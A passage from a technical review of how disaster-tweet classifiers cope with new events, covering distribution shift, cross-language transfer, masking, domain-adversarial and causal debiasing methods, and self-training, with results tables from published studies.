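The wording of posts under a label can also change because their subject changes from one event to the next. In CrisisLexT26, "other useful information" covered suspects after the Boston bombings, the inquiry after a train crash in Spain, and seismological details after earthquakes. A classifier that was trained on this label only in earthquakes has no examples linking it to posts about suspects. Wording also depends on who is posting. An eyewitness describes a flood differently from a newspaper, and the share of tweets from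 eyewitnesses ranged from 0% in one crisis to 54% in another.

### When the same words deserve another label

Under concept shift, a classifier can mislabel a post even if every word in it appeared in the training data, because the correct label depends on circumstances the post doesn't describe. For example, "Power's out on Elm Row" is routine in a storm that has cut off half the county, since responders already know about the outage. The same post is urgent if only Elm Row has lost power and the care home there has residents on oxygen machines.

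The correct label for the same words can also change between warning and recovery. On the evening before a flood, someone might post "School gym open from 6, bring blankets" to tell evacuees where to sleep. A week later, someone might post the same words to ask donors for blankets. Under HumAID's scheme, the first post would probably be labelled "displaced people and evacuations" and the second "rescue, volunteering or donation effort".

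To protect privacy, Olteanu and colleagues hid each post's time and its author's name from the people who labelled CrisisLexT26, so the labellers could not have used the time to make this distinction. A classifier trained on their labels therefore can't learn how timing changes a post's meaning. Olteanu and colleagues also recruited labellers from the country where each disaster took place, or from a neighbouring country with the same language. This helped with dialect and local references, but any national difference in what counts as useful or worth reporting also became part of the labels.

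No study seems to measure concept shift in disaster posts separately from the other two. The closest evidence comes from the COVID-19 task of TREC-IS, where the link between a post's type and its priority changed. The posts also differed, though, so some of the change may reflect their content rather than a new standard of urgency. When datasets define labels differently, as in the Hurricane Dorian test, the effect can be the same as concept shift even though nothing about the disaster has changed.

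### Which shifts can a team detect without labels?

A team can detect covariate shift without labels by training a second classifier to tell old posts from new ones. If that classifier does better than chance on posts it has not seen, p(x) has changed. The test will nearly always find a change, because hashtags such as #HarnbyFlood appear only in the new posts, but it doesn't show whether the change affects the labels.

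Label shift can be estimated without labels, but only under the assumption that p(x | y) has stayed the same. The share of posts that the classifier flags, q, equals rπ + f(1 − π). If r and f are known from past events, the new share of requests is:

π = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the Florence example, the classifier would flag 2.68% of the tweets, and the formula correctly gives 0.87%. But when a label is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the estimate. If the rate had risen unnoticed from 0.02 to 0.03, the classifier would flag 3.67% of the tweets and the formula would return 2.1%, more than twice the true share. An increase in requests could also raise the flagged share, so we can't tell from that share alone whether requests or false alarms have increased.

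Concept shift can't be detected from unlabelled posts. Two floods could produce exactly the same posts, with "power's out" being urgent in only one. Any statistic computed from the text would be identical for both, so the team couldn't use it to tell which flood it was facing. To detect the shift, someone who knows the situation has to read and label some of the posts.

### Earthquakes and floods in several languages

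All three shifts usually occur together when the new disaster is in a different country. Place and agency names change, and the language may too. The mix of posts is also likely to change, since disasters in rich countries cause more economic damage but affect and kill fewer people, according to UN figures that Olteanu and colleagues cite. A post with the same words may also need a different response where the emergency services work differently.

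Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016), in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, tested this on five earthquakes and six floods. They used the six information types of CrisisLexT26 and a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, working from 1,000 words and word pairs. They took the disasters of each type in order of date. For each target they first trained on one earlier disaster, then on all earlier ones of the same type, and finally added 70% of the target's own tweets. The test was always on the other 30%. These are the F1 scores:

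| Target event | One earlier event | All earlier events of the type | With target tweets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica earthquake | 0.57 (Italy) | – | 0.84 |
| Guatemala earthquake | 0.51 (Costa Rica) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Bohol earthquake, Philippines | 0.48 (Guatemala) | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Nepal earthquake | 0.15 (Bohol) | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Queensland floods | 0.51 (Philippines) | – | 0.85 |
| Alberta floods | 0.61 (Queensland) | 0.40 | 0.79 |
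| Manila floods | 0.53 (Alberta) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Colorado floods | 0.48 (Manila) | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sardinia floods | 0.29 (Colorado) | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Classifiers trained on one earlier event scored 0.46 on average. For the seven target events with several earlier events, training on all of them raised the average from 0.44 to 0.54. The score rose for five targets, stayed the same for Nepal and fell for Alberta. Adding tweets from the target event to the training data brought every score to between 0.79 and 0.88.

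The gap between the last two columns probably overstates how much accuracy falls when the event is new. Ten of the eleven events came from CrisisLexT26, in which Olteanu and colleagues had kept retweets and near-copies. The three most repeated messages and their near-copies made up 12% to 14% of the tweets with warnings or infrastructure reports. The preparation steps that Imran and colleagues describe do not remove such copies, so some test tweets very likely had a near-copy among the target tweets used for training.

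Nepal's result is the most extreme and the least reliable. Its tweets came from AIDR, where volunteers labelled them, while paid workers labelled the tweets from all the other events. Nguyen and colleagues used a different algorithm, labels and training events and found only a small transfer loss for Nepal, so we can't assume that 0.15 is a typical score for a classifier trained on other events and applied to Nepal.

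Imran and colleagues attribute much of the variation to language. A classifier that works from word counts can't connect "earthquake" with "terremoto", but Italian and Spanish both use "terremoto". In their data, 90% of the tweets about the Italian earthquake were in Italian. Adding these tweets to the training tweets from Costa Rica raised the score for Guatemala from 0.51 to 0.69. The larger training set could explain some of that gain, and they didn't compare it with the effect of adding an equal number of English tweets. But adding tweets about the Philippine floods, which mixed Tagalog and English, to the Queensland tweets lowered the score for Alberta from 0.61 to 0.40.

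Whether the Italian tweets seemed to do harm for Bohol, where people tweeted mainly in English, depends on the measure. Leaving them out raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.76, and putting back only the tenth that were in English gave 0.77. F1 rose only from 0.55 to 0.56 when the Italian tweets were left out, and it fell to 0.51 when the English ones were put back.

Language may matter as much as the type of disaster. A classifier trained on the Colorado floods scored 0.29 on the Sardinia floods, the same type of event in another language. One trained on the Sardinia floods scored 0.46 on the Italian earthquake, a different type of event in the same language. The comparison is rough because the classifiers were tested on different events. Training on a disaster in the same country did not guarantee success either. A classifier trained on the Bohol earthquake in the Philippines scored only 0.26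 on earlier floods there, though this rose to 0.58 when Imran and colleagues added the Manila floods to the training data.

### Multilingual models and translation

Differences in vocabulary are much less of a problem for newer language models. A multilingual model such as XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa trained on text in 100 languages, gives "earthquake" and "terremoto" similar internal representations. Alternatively, a program can translate every post into English before classification.

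Sánchez and colleagues classified posts by relevance rather than information type. In their experiments, training on English data often worked better than training on the little data available in the target language. The table shows the best F1 score among the seven text representations they compared.

| Training tweets | Spanish, earthquakes | Spanish, explosion | Italian, earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
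| Target language, same type | 0.83 | – | 0.75 |
| Target language, other types | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| English, same type | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| English, other types | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| English, all types | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| English and target language, all types | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

To classify Spanish-language tweets about earthquakes, the team had 2,822 training tweets in Spanish about earlier earthquakes and 35,720 in English about other types of disaster. The larger and more varied English set seems to have more than made up for the change in both language and disaster type. Translating into English and then applying BERT gave the best result for these earthquakes in every row of the table.

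The scores are probably somewhat too high. The test events had few irrelevant tweets, so Sánchez and colleagues added some from other events, and translated English ones where the target language had too few. These added tweets may be easier to reject than the irrelevant posts in a real Spanish or Italian stream. Choosing the best of seven representations after seeing the results also raises the scores slightly.

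Earlier studies that Sánchez and colleagues summarise had more varied results. Torres and Vaca (2019) trained classifiers on earthquake tweets in one language and tested them on another, reaching a macro-F1 of 86% from Spanish to English but 77% from English to Spanish. Khare and colleagues (2018) reported an average F1 of 60% across English, Spanish and Italian. Lorini and colleagues (2019) found that a flood classifier performed better with 300 labelled posts in the target language than with none.

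All of these are European languages with plenty of text for training language models. Labelled disaster posts in other languages remain scarce. English accounts for 84% of the tweets that Sánchez and colleagues merged, and HumAID contains only English. For the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, Alam and colleagues had 172,067 tweets from the affected area and kept 19,988 after removing those in other languages. *CrisisBench* points out that some older collections mix languages without marking each tweet's language. According to *CrisiLangs* (2026), the few other resources include a collection of Arabic tweets, a set of humanitarian documents in English, French and Spanish, and a 2024 system by Vitiugin and Purohit that finds and ranks requests for help in English, Spanish and Turkish.

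Translation quality varies widely outside the best-supported languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four freely available models on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages, scoring each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. They suggest a score of at least 40 for translations used to build a picture of a situation. The best model on average, Meta's NLLB-200, scored 41 for translation into English and 32 for translation out of it. Sorting posts requires only translation into English, but there NLLB-200 scored 62 from Tagalog and 6 from Dari, a language of Afghanistan. Another model, Aya-101, scored 34 from Dari. Most of the texts were articles and reports, which are easier to translate than misspelled posts.

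A model can also misjudge a post's urgency when the language changes. Ticona and Anastasopoulos had a language model write 100 short disaster scenarios, machine-translated them into 29 languages and had Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, rate the urgency of each. It rated a major gas leak in a residential area critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a usable answer for more than a fifth of the scenarios. The translations may have caused some of these problems.

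Human annotators were reportedly much more consistent. However, only eight people took part, and different people annotated the English and translated versions of a scenario, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from differences in personal judgement.

Larger models seem less sensitive to language. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) tested six models on identifying human-rights content, with instructions in up to seven languages, including Lingala and Burmese. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini Flash 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 all scored an F1 above 0.75 with little variation. Scores for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, varied by 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the language of the instructions.

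The paper credits multilingual training rather than size for this stability, but the two unstable models were also small, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations. The test also varied the language of the instructions, whereas in a disaster abroad the posts are in another language. People also don't always write that language in its usual script. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a test by Khullar and colleagues on health messages in six South Asian languages, in which models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 judged urgency less well when people had typed the messages in the Latin alphabet.

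## Can a classifier be trained to ignore the details of past events?

It can, to some extent. Several methods make a classifier rely less on place names, hashtags and casualty figures, and most raise its scores on new events by a few points. These methods need no posts from the new event, so a team could have the classifier ready before a disaster. They address covariate shift, the change in words and topics between events, but can't correct for a change in how common each label is.

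### Masking

The simplest method is masking. A program replaces many of the names, hashtags and numbers in the training posts with blanks, so the classifier has to learn the label from the other words. For example, "12 people stuck at Weir Cottages, send a boat #HarnbySOS" becomes "___ people stuck at ___, send a boat ___".

Seeberger and colleagues trained BERT on posts in which each name, hashtag or number had an 80% chance of being masked, then tested it on later events. Masking raised macro-F1 by 0.5 points on HumAID, 2.5 on CrisisLexT26 and 2.2 on TREC-IS. The gains came from recall. On TREC-IS, recall rose from 49.5% to 54.9% while precision fell from 56.5% to 54.6%, a trade-off an emergency team would probably accept.

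### Pre-training on tweets without names

Masking during the final training leaves BERT's earlier training unchanged. In 2022, Seeberger and Riedhammer also extended the earlier training. They replaced each name, date, number, hashtag or link with a placeholder for its type, so the example above would read "NUMBER people stuck at LOCATION, send a boat HASHTAG". Before training BERT on the labels, they continued its original exercise of filling in missing words, using these rewritten tweets. They selected half of the placeholders but only a tenth of the ordinary words for this exercise, aiming to teach BERT how people write about disasters regardless of the place.

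They trained on 51 TREC-IS events and tested on 21 others. They also set aside a tenth of the training tweets, which shows how each version did on events it already knew. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Version of BERT | Known events, 25 types | New events, 25 types | Known events, actionable types | New events, actionable types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pre-training | 0.531 | 0.269 | 0.513 | 0.236 |
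| Extra pre-training on ordinary tweets | 0.551 | 0.245 | 0.546 | 0.229 |
| Extra pre-training with placeholders | 0.481 | 0.307 | 0.444 | 0.306 |

The three versions rank in the opposite order on new events from their order on known ones. A researcher who chose a model by its score on a random split would have picked the worst of the three for the next disaster. This reversal is also the best evidence that event-specific cues matter, because hiding them lowered scores on known events and raised scores on new ones.

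Placeholders helped little without the extra pre-training. BERT trained directly on the rewritten tweets scored 0.276 over all types and 0.242 on the actionable ones, barely above ordinary BERT. Presumably, BERT's original training text contained no such placeholders, so the model needed further training on text that did.

Seeberger and Riedhammer then used the structure of the TREC-IS labels. The 25 types fall into four groups: reports, requests, calls to action and other. Their classifier predicts both the group and the type, and its training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

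L = 0.1 × L_group + 0.9 × L_type

Rescue requests and requests for goods are both rare, but together with requests for information they give the classifier more examples of what a request looks like. The best of four designs raised F1 on the actionable types from 0.306 to 0.335, but barely changed the average over all types (0.307 to 0.312). It did better on rare actionable types but worse on the group of reports, which has the most types.

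The full system improved results on shootings, typhoons, storms, tornadoes, floods and COVID-19, and slightly worsened them on fires, explosions and a hostage-taking. The program that found the names also missed some, and had an F1 of 0.692 on 300 tweets that Seeberger and Riedhammer checked by hand.

### Training against a second classifier

Masking works only on details that a program can recognise, whereas adversarial training does not need those details to be identified in advance. A network called the encoder turns each post into an internal representation, which two classifiers then use. The first predicts the post's label, and the second predicts which event the post came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate. If the second classifier can no longer tell the 2013 Colorado floods from the 2012 Philippine floods, the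 representation should contain little that is specific to either.

*Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* applied this to priority in 2020, using a technique called gradient reversal. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which an error changes when a weight in the network changes, and training normally moves each weight against it. Let L_r be the error in priority and L_e the error in naming the event. For a weight θ in the encoder and a step size η, the update is:

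θ ← θ − η × (∂L_r/∂θ − λ × ∂L_e/∂θ)

The minus sign before λ causes the reversal. Without it, the encoder would learn to do both tasks well. The event classifier's own weights still move in the normal direction, so it keeps getting better at using whatever event cues remain.

Suppose the gradient for one weight is −0.2 for priority and −0.5 for the event, with η = 0.01 and λ = 1. Training on priority alone would raise the weight by 0.002, and training on both tasks without reversal would raise it by 0.007. With reversal, the weight falls by 0.003, because raising it would improve event identification more than priority judgments.

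The experiment used 18,283 tweets, with high and critical posts merged into one class. Links, hashtags and user names were already gone from the text, so the adversarial training had to deal mainly with place names and other wording. Each test held out one event and trained on the others of its type. The table shows the average F1 for the urgent class with two ways of representing words, BERT and the older GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers:

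| Test events | GloVe, ordinary training | GloVe, adversarial | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.378 | 0.403 | 0.321 | 0.342 |
| Floods | 0.335 | 0.420 | 0.346 | 0.416 |
| Typhoons | 0.246 | 0.286 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Attacks | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.247 |
| Floods and typhoons mixed | 0.315 | 0.289 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

Adversarial training helped with all three types of natural disaster, most of all floods. On tweets from the 2012 Philippine floods, a classifier with ordinary training missed a plea from a flooded hospital that had no food for its patients, and wrongly marked as urgent several tweets that mostly named places in Manila. The adversarially trained classifier got these right. An analysis of which words influenced the results also showed that it gave less weight to locations and more to phrases such as "mandatory evacuations".

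The absolute scores are still low, and probably slightly too high. The paper uses the training round with the best F1 for the urgent class and describes no separate validation events, so that round may have been chosen using the test event. The same is true of ordinary training, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the scores themselves. Some tests also had very little training data, such as the one on the 2015 Nepal earthquake, where the classifier learned from 815 tweets.

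The benefit disappeared when the training events were of different kinds. On a set of attacks that included bombings, shootings and explosions, adversarial training with BERT did worse than ordinary training. To check whether the mix of event types was the cause, the researchers combined floods with typhoons, and again found no gain. One plausible reason is that "gunman" distinguishes a shooting from bombings just as "Boulder" distinguishes one flood from others, so the encoder has to discard "gunman" too, even though the word is useful in any shooting.

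Adversarial training also has difficulty with label shift, where the share of posts with each label differs between events. In the HumAID training data for Hurricanes Maria and Florence, Maria accounts for 54% of the tweets but 93% of the urgent requests, so knowing that a tweet is a request helps to identify the hurricane. An encoder that removed every clue to the event would therefore also remove some of the information that distinguishes requests from other posts. The more the label shares differ between past events, the more adversarial training can harm classification.

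Results elsewhere are mixed too. *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift* tested the same kind of network on product reviews, and average accuracy was 81.8% with gradient reversal and 82.9% without it. The paper speculates that dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, already prevents the network from depending on individual words.

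### The causal method of 2025

Seeberger and colleagues combined masking with two other parts in a method based on a causal diagram. In the diagram, the event (E) can affect the label (Y) by two routes. In the first route, E → P → Y, the event shapes what people write in a post (P), and the post's content determines its label. In the second, E → Y, the event affects the label directly, as when a classifier learns that anything tagged #HarnbySOS is a request. The method is meant to keep the first route and block the second.

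Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled posts from a past flood at Harnby. One post, labelled as an urgent request, reads "Gran's on the roof at 6 Weir Cottages, send a boat #HarnbySOS".

A program first picks out the bias tokens, which are names, hashtags and numbers such as "Weir Cottages", "#HarnbySOS" and "6". A small network called the bias model receives only these tokens and predicts the post's label. Its prediction, ŷ_b, might give "request" a probability of 0.9 if most training posts with #HarnbySOS were requests.

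The main model reads the whole post. BERT turns it into a list of vectors, h₁ to h_m, one for each word or piece of a word. An attention query, a small set of learned weights, then decides how much each vector counts. There is one query for each event type, so this post uses the one for floods:

a = softmax(HW + b)

R = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_m h_m

Here H contains all the vectors, W and b belong to the flood query, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The query might give a weight of 0.4 to "roof", 0.3 to "boat" and 0.3 to everything else. A final layer turns the sum R into the main model's prediction, ŷ_m. All event types share BERT and this final layer, but only flood posts change the flood query. If all event types shared one query, the types with the most posts would largely determine which words get the most weight.

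During training, the method mixes the two predictions:

ŷ = (1 − α)ŷ_m + αŷ_b

Seeberger and colleagues set α to 0.1. If the main model gives "request" only 0.3, the mixed prediction is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The training algorithm then minimises a joint loss:

L = L_main + λL_bias

For this post, L_main is −ln 0.36, or 1.02, and L_bias is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. With λ at 0.2, the total is 1.04.

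Mixing in the bias model's prediction changes how strongly a post affects the main model. The slope of L_main with respect to the main model's probability has a magnitude of (1 − α) ÷ ŷ, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.36 = 2.5 for this post. If the bias tokens had been weak evidence for the label and the bias model had given "request" a probability of only 0.1, ŷ would have been 0.28 and the slope 3.2. Because the hashtag gives away the label, the post has about a fifth less influence on the main model. Posts whose labels can't be guessed from names and numbers have more influence on what the main model learns.

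Masking adds to this by blanking each bias token with a 50% chance, so the main model trains without #HarnbySOS in about half of the passes.

For a new event, the team discards the bias model and uses ŷ_m alone. If a flood hits Kelby, another invented town, and someone posts "Two kids on the roof of the Swan, send a boat #KelbyFlood", the main model processes the full, unmasked text using its flood query. "On the roof" and "send a boat" should still indicate a request.

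*Evolving to the Future* (2024) had already applied a similar idea to fake news. It trains a predictor that receives the average of all posts about an event in place of each individual post, so its prediction can depend only on the event. The 2025 method uses names and numbers to represent the event, which isolates it less cleanly because names and numbers may also be evidence for the label. For example, "17 dead" includes a number but is also the reason to label a post as a casualty report.

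One comparison suggests this is a real problem. When Seeberger and colleagues trained the bias model before the main model, macro-F1 fell to between 20% and 26% on all three datasets. They think the bias model had learned more than bias, which kept the main model from learning essential features. Training the two together, with a small α, avoided this drop.

### Scores on later events

The test split each dataset by date and used broader labels than usual. The 25 TREC-IS types were merged into seven, and HumAID's missing people joined its injured and dead, so the TREC-IS scores can't be compared with those from the contest. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs:

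| Training method | HumAID | CrisisLexT26 | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Masking only | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Adversarial, all event types together | 69.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Corsair | 68.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Causal method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Causal method, one query for all event types | 70.5 | 54.6 | 53.3 |
| Causal method, no bias model | 70.2 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
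| Causal method, no masking | 70.3 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

Corsair is an earlier method that trains a classifier normally and corrects its predictions afterwards. It estimates how much the bias tokens alone would have shifted each prediction and removes that effect.

The causal method scored highest on every dataset, beating ordinary BERT by 2.1, 4.4 and 3.7 points. It also beat several small language models that had only the labelling instructions and a few examples. Most of the improvement over BERT was again in recall, which rose from 49.6% to 56.4% on CrisisLexT26 while precision fell from 59.0% to 58.4%.

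Masking alone produced about half of the average gain. A team with limited technical staff could reasonably use only masking, since it requires just a few lines of code and a program that finds names.

Removing any one of the three parts lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but the model still beat ordinary BERT by at least 1.6 points, so no single part explains the whole improvement. The bias model mattered most on HumAID and the separate queries mattered most on TREC-IS, while the two mattered about equally on CrisisLexT26. None of these versions removed all three parts while keeping the attention layer, so some of the gain may come from a better way of combining BERT's vectors.

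The gains are statistically significant except the one over Corsair on TREC-IS. But the significance test compares five training runs on the same 19 test events, so it doesn't show that the gains would hold for other disasters. Seeberger and colleagues also don't report scores for individual labels, so a single label could account for most of a gain.

These methods seem to help less with stronger language models. The causal method brought only slight improvements when DeBERTa replaced BERT. Because no classifier in the test was trained on the target events, it isn't known how much of the transfer loss these methods recover.

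### What the models retain about past events

Seeberger and colleagues also used a probing test to check whether the main model had lost information about specific events. They took its internal representations of the training posts from HumAID and CrisisLexT26 and trained a very simple classifier on 5% of them to identify the event, repeating this 25 times. If such a classifier can identify the event, the information must be easy to find in the representations.

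The bias model's representations were good for identifying the event and its type but poor for predicting the information type. The main model's representations were good for predicting the information type and poor for identifying the event, but they still revealed the event type, as expected when the model uses a separate query for each event type. The contrast between the models is not very impressive, because the bias model receives only names, hashtags and numbers and was unlikely to predict the information type well.

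Ordinary BERT's representations gave the best predictions of information type on the training events, but did worse than the main model's on the test events. The same reversal appeared in 2022 with placeholders. In both cases, the classifier that did best on familiar events apparently did so partly by learning details that were useless for later ones.

### More varied cues

Instead of removing particular cues, training can force a classifier to use many different ones. *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift* gives a network five sets of attention weights and adds a penalty when they overlap:

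L_d = average of ‖AᵢᵀAⱼ‖² over pairs of sets i and j

The penalty is zero if no two sets put weight on the same words, though one set is exempt so that it can learn freely. If one set relies on "Houston", another has to put weight on a different word, perhaps "trapped", which may still work in the next hurricane.

The researchers trained the network on tweets about Hurricane Harvey to recognise those that describe an action, such as someone sending food. Its accuracy rose with the penalty from 74.3% to 75.7% on tweets about Hurricane Florence, and from 64.3% to 65.1% on tweets about Hurricane Irma. Guessing would give 50%. The Florence test had only about 400 tweets after balancing, so the improvement there was five or six tweets, too few to be sure that the penalty helped.

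In *CAMO*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to posts with both text and images. Their second classifier predicts the event type rather than the event, and they tested on types absent from training, which is harder. Their system recognised informative posts in CrisisMMD with an average accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 89.1% for the best competing method. It was ahead on hurricanes and wildfires but behind on earthquakes and floods. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, performance fell more without the parts that align text with images and blend training examples than without the adversarial part.

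### When the removed details matter

The causal method needs the event type as input so that it can choose a query. This is easy to supply for a flood or an earthquake, but a meteor impact would have no query of its own, and an earthquake that sets off fires would need two. The version with one query for all types doesn't need this input. It scored 0.2 to 1.7 points lower, but still higher than masking alone on all three datasets. As with relevance filters, the general version is the safer choice if the event type isn't known in advance.

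A harder objection to masking is that it can remove the names and numbers responders often need most. *A Twitter Tale of Three Hurricanes* points out that the name of a street or bridge can help managers send a rescue team to the right place. If masking removed "6 Weir Cottages" from the post about Gran, responders wouldn't know where to send the boat.

Masking changes the copy of the post that the classifier learns from, but a responder can still read the original. Losing the details is often harmless when the classifier sorts posts by information type, since a request for rescue is the same type whatever street it names. It may matter more when the classifier ranks posts by priority. "2 people trapped" and "200 people trapped" look identical once the number is masked, so a classifier trained on many such posts has little reason to rank the second higher. The main tests of masking and of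 the causal method scored information types, so they don't show whether either method makes priority rankings worse.

Boros, Lejeune and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach in *Adapting Transformers for Detecting Emergency Events on Social Media*. They highlighted names and hashtags in TREC-IS tweets and reported considerable improvements. This may be compatible with the success of placeholders. The presence of an address is useful evidence in any disaster, because people who need rescue tend to say where they are, but the specific address is useful only in one disaster. A placeholder removes the specific address while still showing that the post contained one, whereas a plain blank removes both pieces of information.

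A related option is to restate details in relative terms. A time such as "two hours after the levee broke" can mean much the same in the next flood, unlike a calendar date. *STAGE* (2026) tested a system on a different task, finding causal links between tweets. The system's score on wildfire tweets was 0.328 lower after training on a hurricane than after training on the wildfire data, and several simpler systems transferred better. *STAGE* suggests that the absolute dates and coordinates in the system's input may be the cause, and proposes using relative times and positions instead.

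A team can also use a separate program to extract the details. *HUMAID-NER* marks ten kinds of detail in HumAID tweets, including places, casualties, numbers of displaced people and supplies needed, and trains one model to extract them and classify the tweet. Its F1 score for extraction was 84%. That figure is probably optimistic for a new disaster, because rules and existing software produced the annotations and the test tweets came from the same events as the training tweets. A team could still combine the two methods. A classifier trained with masking could identify the post about Gran as a request, and an extraction program could then pass "6 Weir Cottages" to rescuers with a boat.

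## How much do posts from the new event itself help?

Once a disaster has begun, a classifier can learn the new event's place names and hashtags instead of just having those of past events masked, and this usually helps a good deal. Even unlabelled posts can recover about half of the accuracy that a relevance filter loses on a new disaster. Labelled posts help more, but people have to spend time labelling them, so the main practical difference between the methods is how many labelled posts each one needs.

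### Unlabelled posts

The simplest method is self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own guesses. Li, Caragea and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster Response Aided by Tweet Classification with a Domain Adaptation Approach*, used it to build a relevance filter:

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each word separately, on labelled tweets from a past disaster.
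2. Use it to classify unlabelled tweets from the new disaster.
3. Pick the tweets it is most confident about, up to ten for each label, and treat its guesses as correct. These guesses are pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the classifier on the past tweets and the pseudo-labelled ones together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the labels of the remaining tweets stop changing.

Each retraining mixes two estimates of how often a word w appears in tweets with a label c:

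P(w | c) = (1 − γ) × P_past(w | c) + γ × P_new(w | c)

The weight γ starts at 0 and grows by a fixed step each round, so the new event gradually counts for more.

Suppose "weir" appears in 0.1% of both the relevant and the irrelevant past tweets, so it initially gives no evidence either way. In the pseudo-labelled tweets from Harnby, it appears in 20% of the relevant ones and 0.5% of the others, because people who write "flood" often mention the weir too. With γ at 0.3, the mixed estimates are 6.1% and 0.2%. "Weir" is now strong evidence of relevance, so the filter can classify "Has anyone seen my dad? Last at the weir around 4" as relevant.

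Mistakes spread in the same way. If the filter confidently accepts the football fan's post about flooding the away end with noise, then in the next round it may treat "away" as a sign of the disaster.

Li and colleagues tested 11 pairs of disasters from CrisisLexT6, each time with the earlier disaster as the source. They also tried a version that uses every new tweet in every round, with a probability for each label instead of a firm guess. These are the averages over the 11 pairs:

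| Training data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Past disaster only | 78.7% | 0.861 |
| Past disaster and new tweets with probabilities | 84.6% | 0.931 |
| Past disaster and new tweets with pseudo-labels (self-training) | 86.1% | 0.949 |
| New disaster, labelled by people | 92.1% | 0.968 |

The transfer loss in accuracy was 13.4 points, and self-training recovered 7.4 of them. It recovered a larger share of the loss in AUC, about four-fifths. AUC measures only how well the filter ranks tweets, so much of the remaining error seems to come from a badly placed cut-off. A team might be able to correct this by checking a few dozen posts.

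How much posts from the new event helped depended on the pair of disasters. Using posts from the Boston bombings raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on Hurricane Sandy from 68.7% to 84.1%. Using posts from the explosion in West, Texas, left the accuracy of a classifier trained on the Boston bombings at 94.8%, because the explosion came so soon after the bombings that many people mentioned both events in the same tweet.

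Li and colleagues chose the step for γ and the number of tweets per round by checking the results against labelled tweets from the new disaster, which a team wouldn't have in practice. In a companion paper, *Towards Practical Usage of a Domain Adaptation Algorithm in the Early Hours*, Li, Caragea and Caragea (2017) looked for settings a team could fix in advance. A step of 0.001, five tweets per label per round and 300 rounds gave an average AUC of 0.952 with 4,000 labelled past tweets, as good as the tuned version. With only 500 labelled past tweets, the average was 0.932, still well above the 0.861 for a filter trained on all the past tweets without self-training. These scores may be slightly high, since the settings were chosen on the same 11 pairs.

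The fixed settings use 3,000 tweets from the new disaster. At the average rate after the 2014 earthquake in Chile, a team would have collected that many in about 20 minutes. But each round adds equal numbers of tweets labelled relevant and irrelevant, so half of the 3,000 should be relevant. That suits CrisisLexT6, where about half the tweets are relevant. Olteanu and colleagues found that only 12.4% of tweets from a location query were relevant. At that rate, a team would need at least 12,000 tweets to have 1,500 relevant ones. With fewer, the method would have to add some irrelevant tweets with the label "relevant".

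### Are past labels worth as much as new ones?

Alam, Joty and Imran (2018), in *Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training and Graph Embeddings*, combined two other uses of unlabelled posts. The first is adversarial training, with a second classifier that tries to tell the past event from the new one. The other is a graph that links each tweet to the ten most similar tweets, judged by the average of their word representations. The network has to predict which tweets are neighbours in this graph, which encourages it to represent similar tweets in similar ways. Training minimises three errors together, with the gradient of the last one reversed:

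L = L_label + 10⁻² × L_graph + 10⁻⁸ × L_event

They used the 2015 Nepal earthquake and the 2013 Queensland floods, each in turn as the source and the target. The table gives weighted F1 in percent:

| Training data | Tested on Queensland | Tested on Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the other event | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the graph | 60.5 | 54.8 |
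| The same, with both | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| 100 labels from the target event, with the graph | 75.1 | 52.3 |
| 500 labels from the target event, with the graph | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| All labels from the target event, no unlabelled tweets | 80.2 | 60.9 |

The full method recovered 5.4 of the 7.3 points lost on Nepal, but only 6.8 of the 21.1 lost on Queensland. Some 6,000 labels from Queensland were nearly as useful for classifying Nepal posts as 500 local labels, while 7,000 labels from Nepal were less useful for classifying Queensland posts than 100 local labels.

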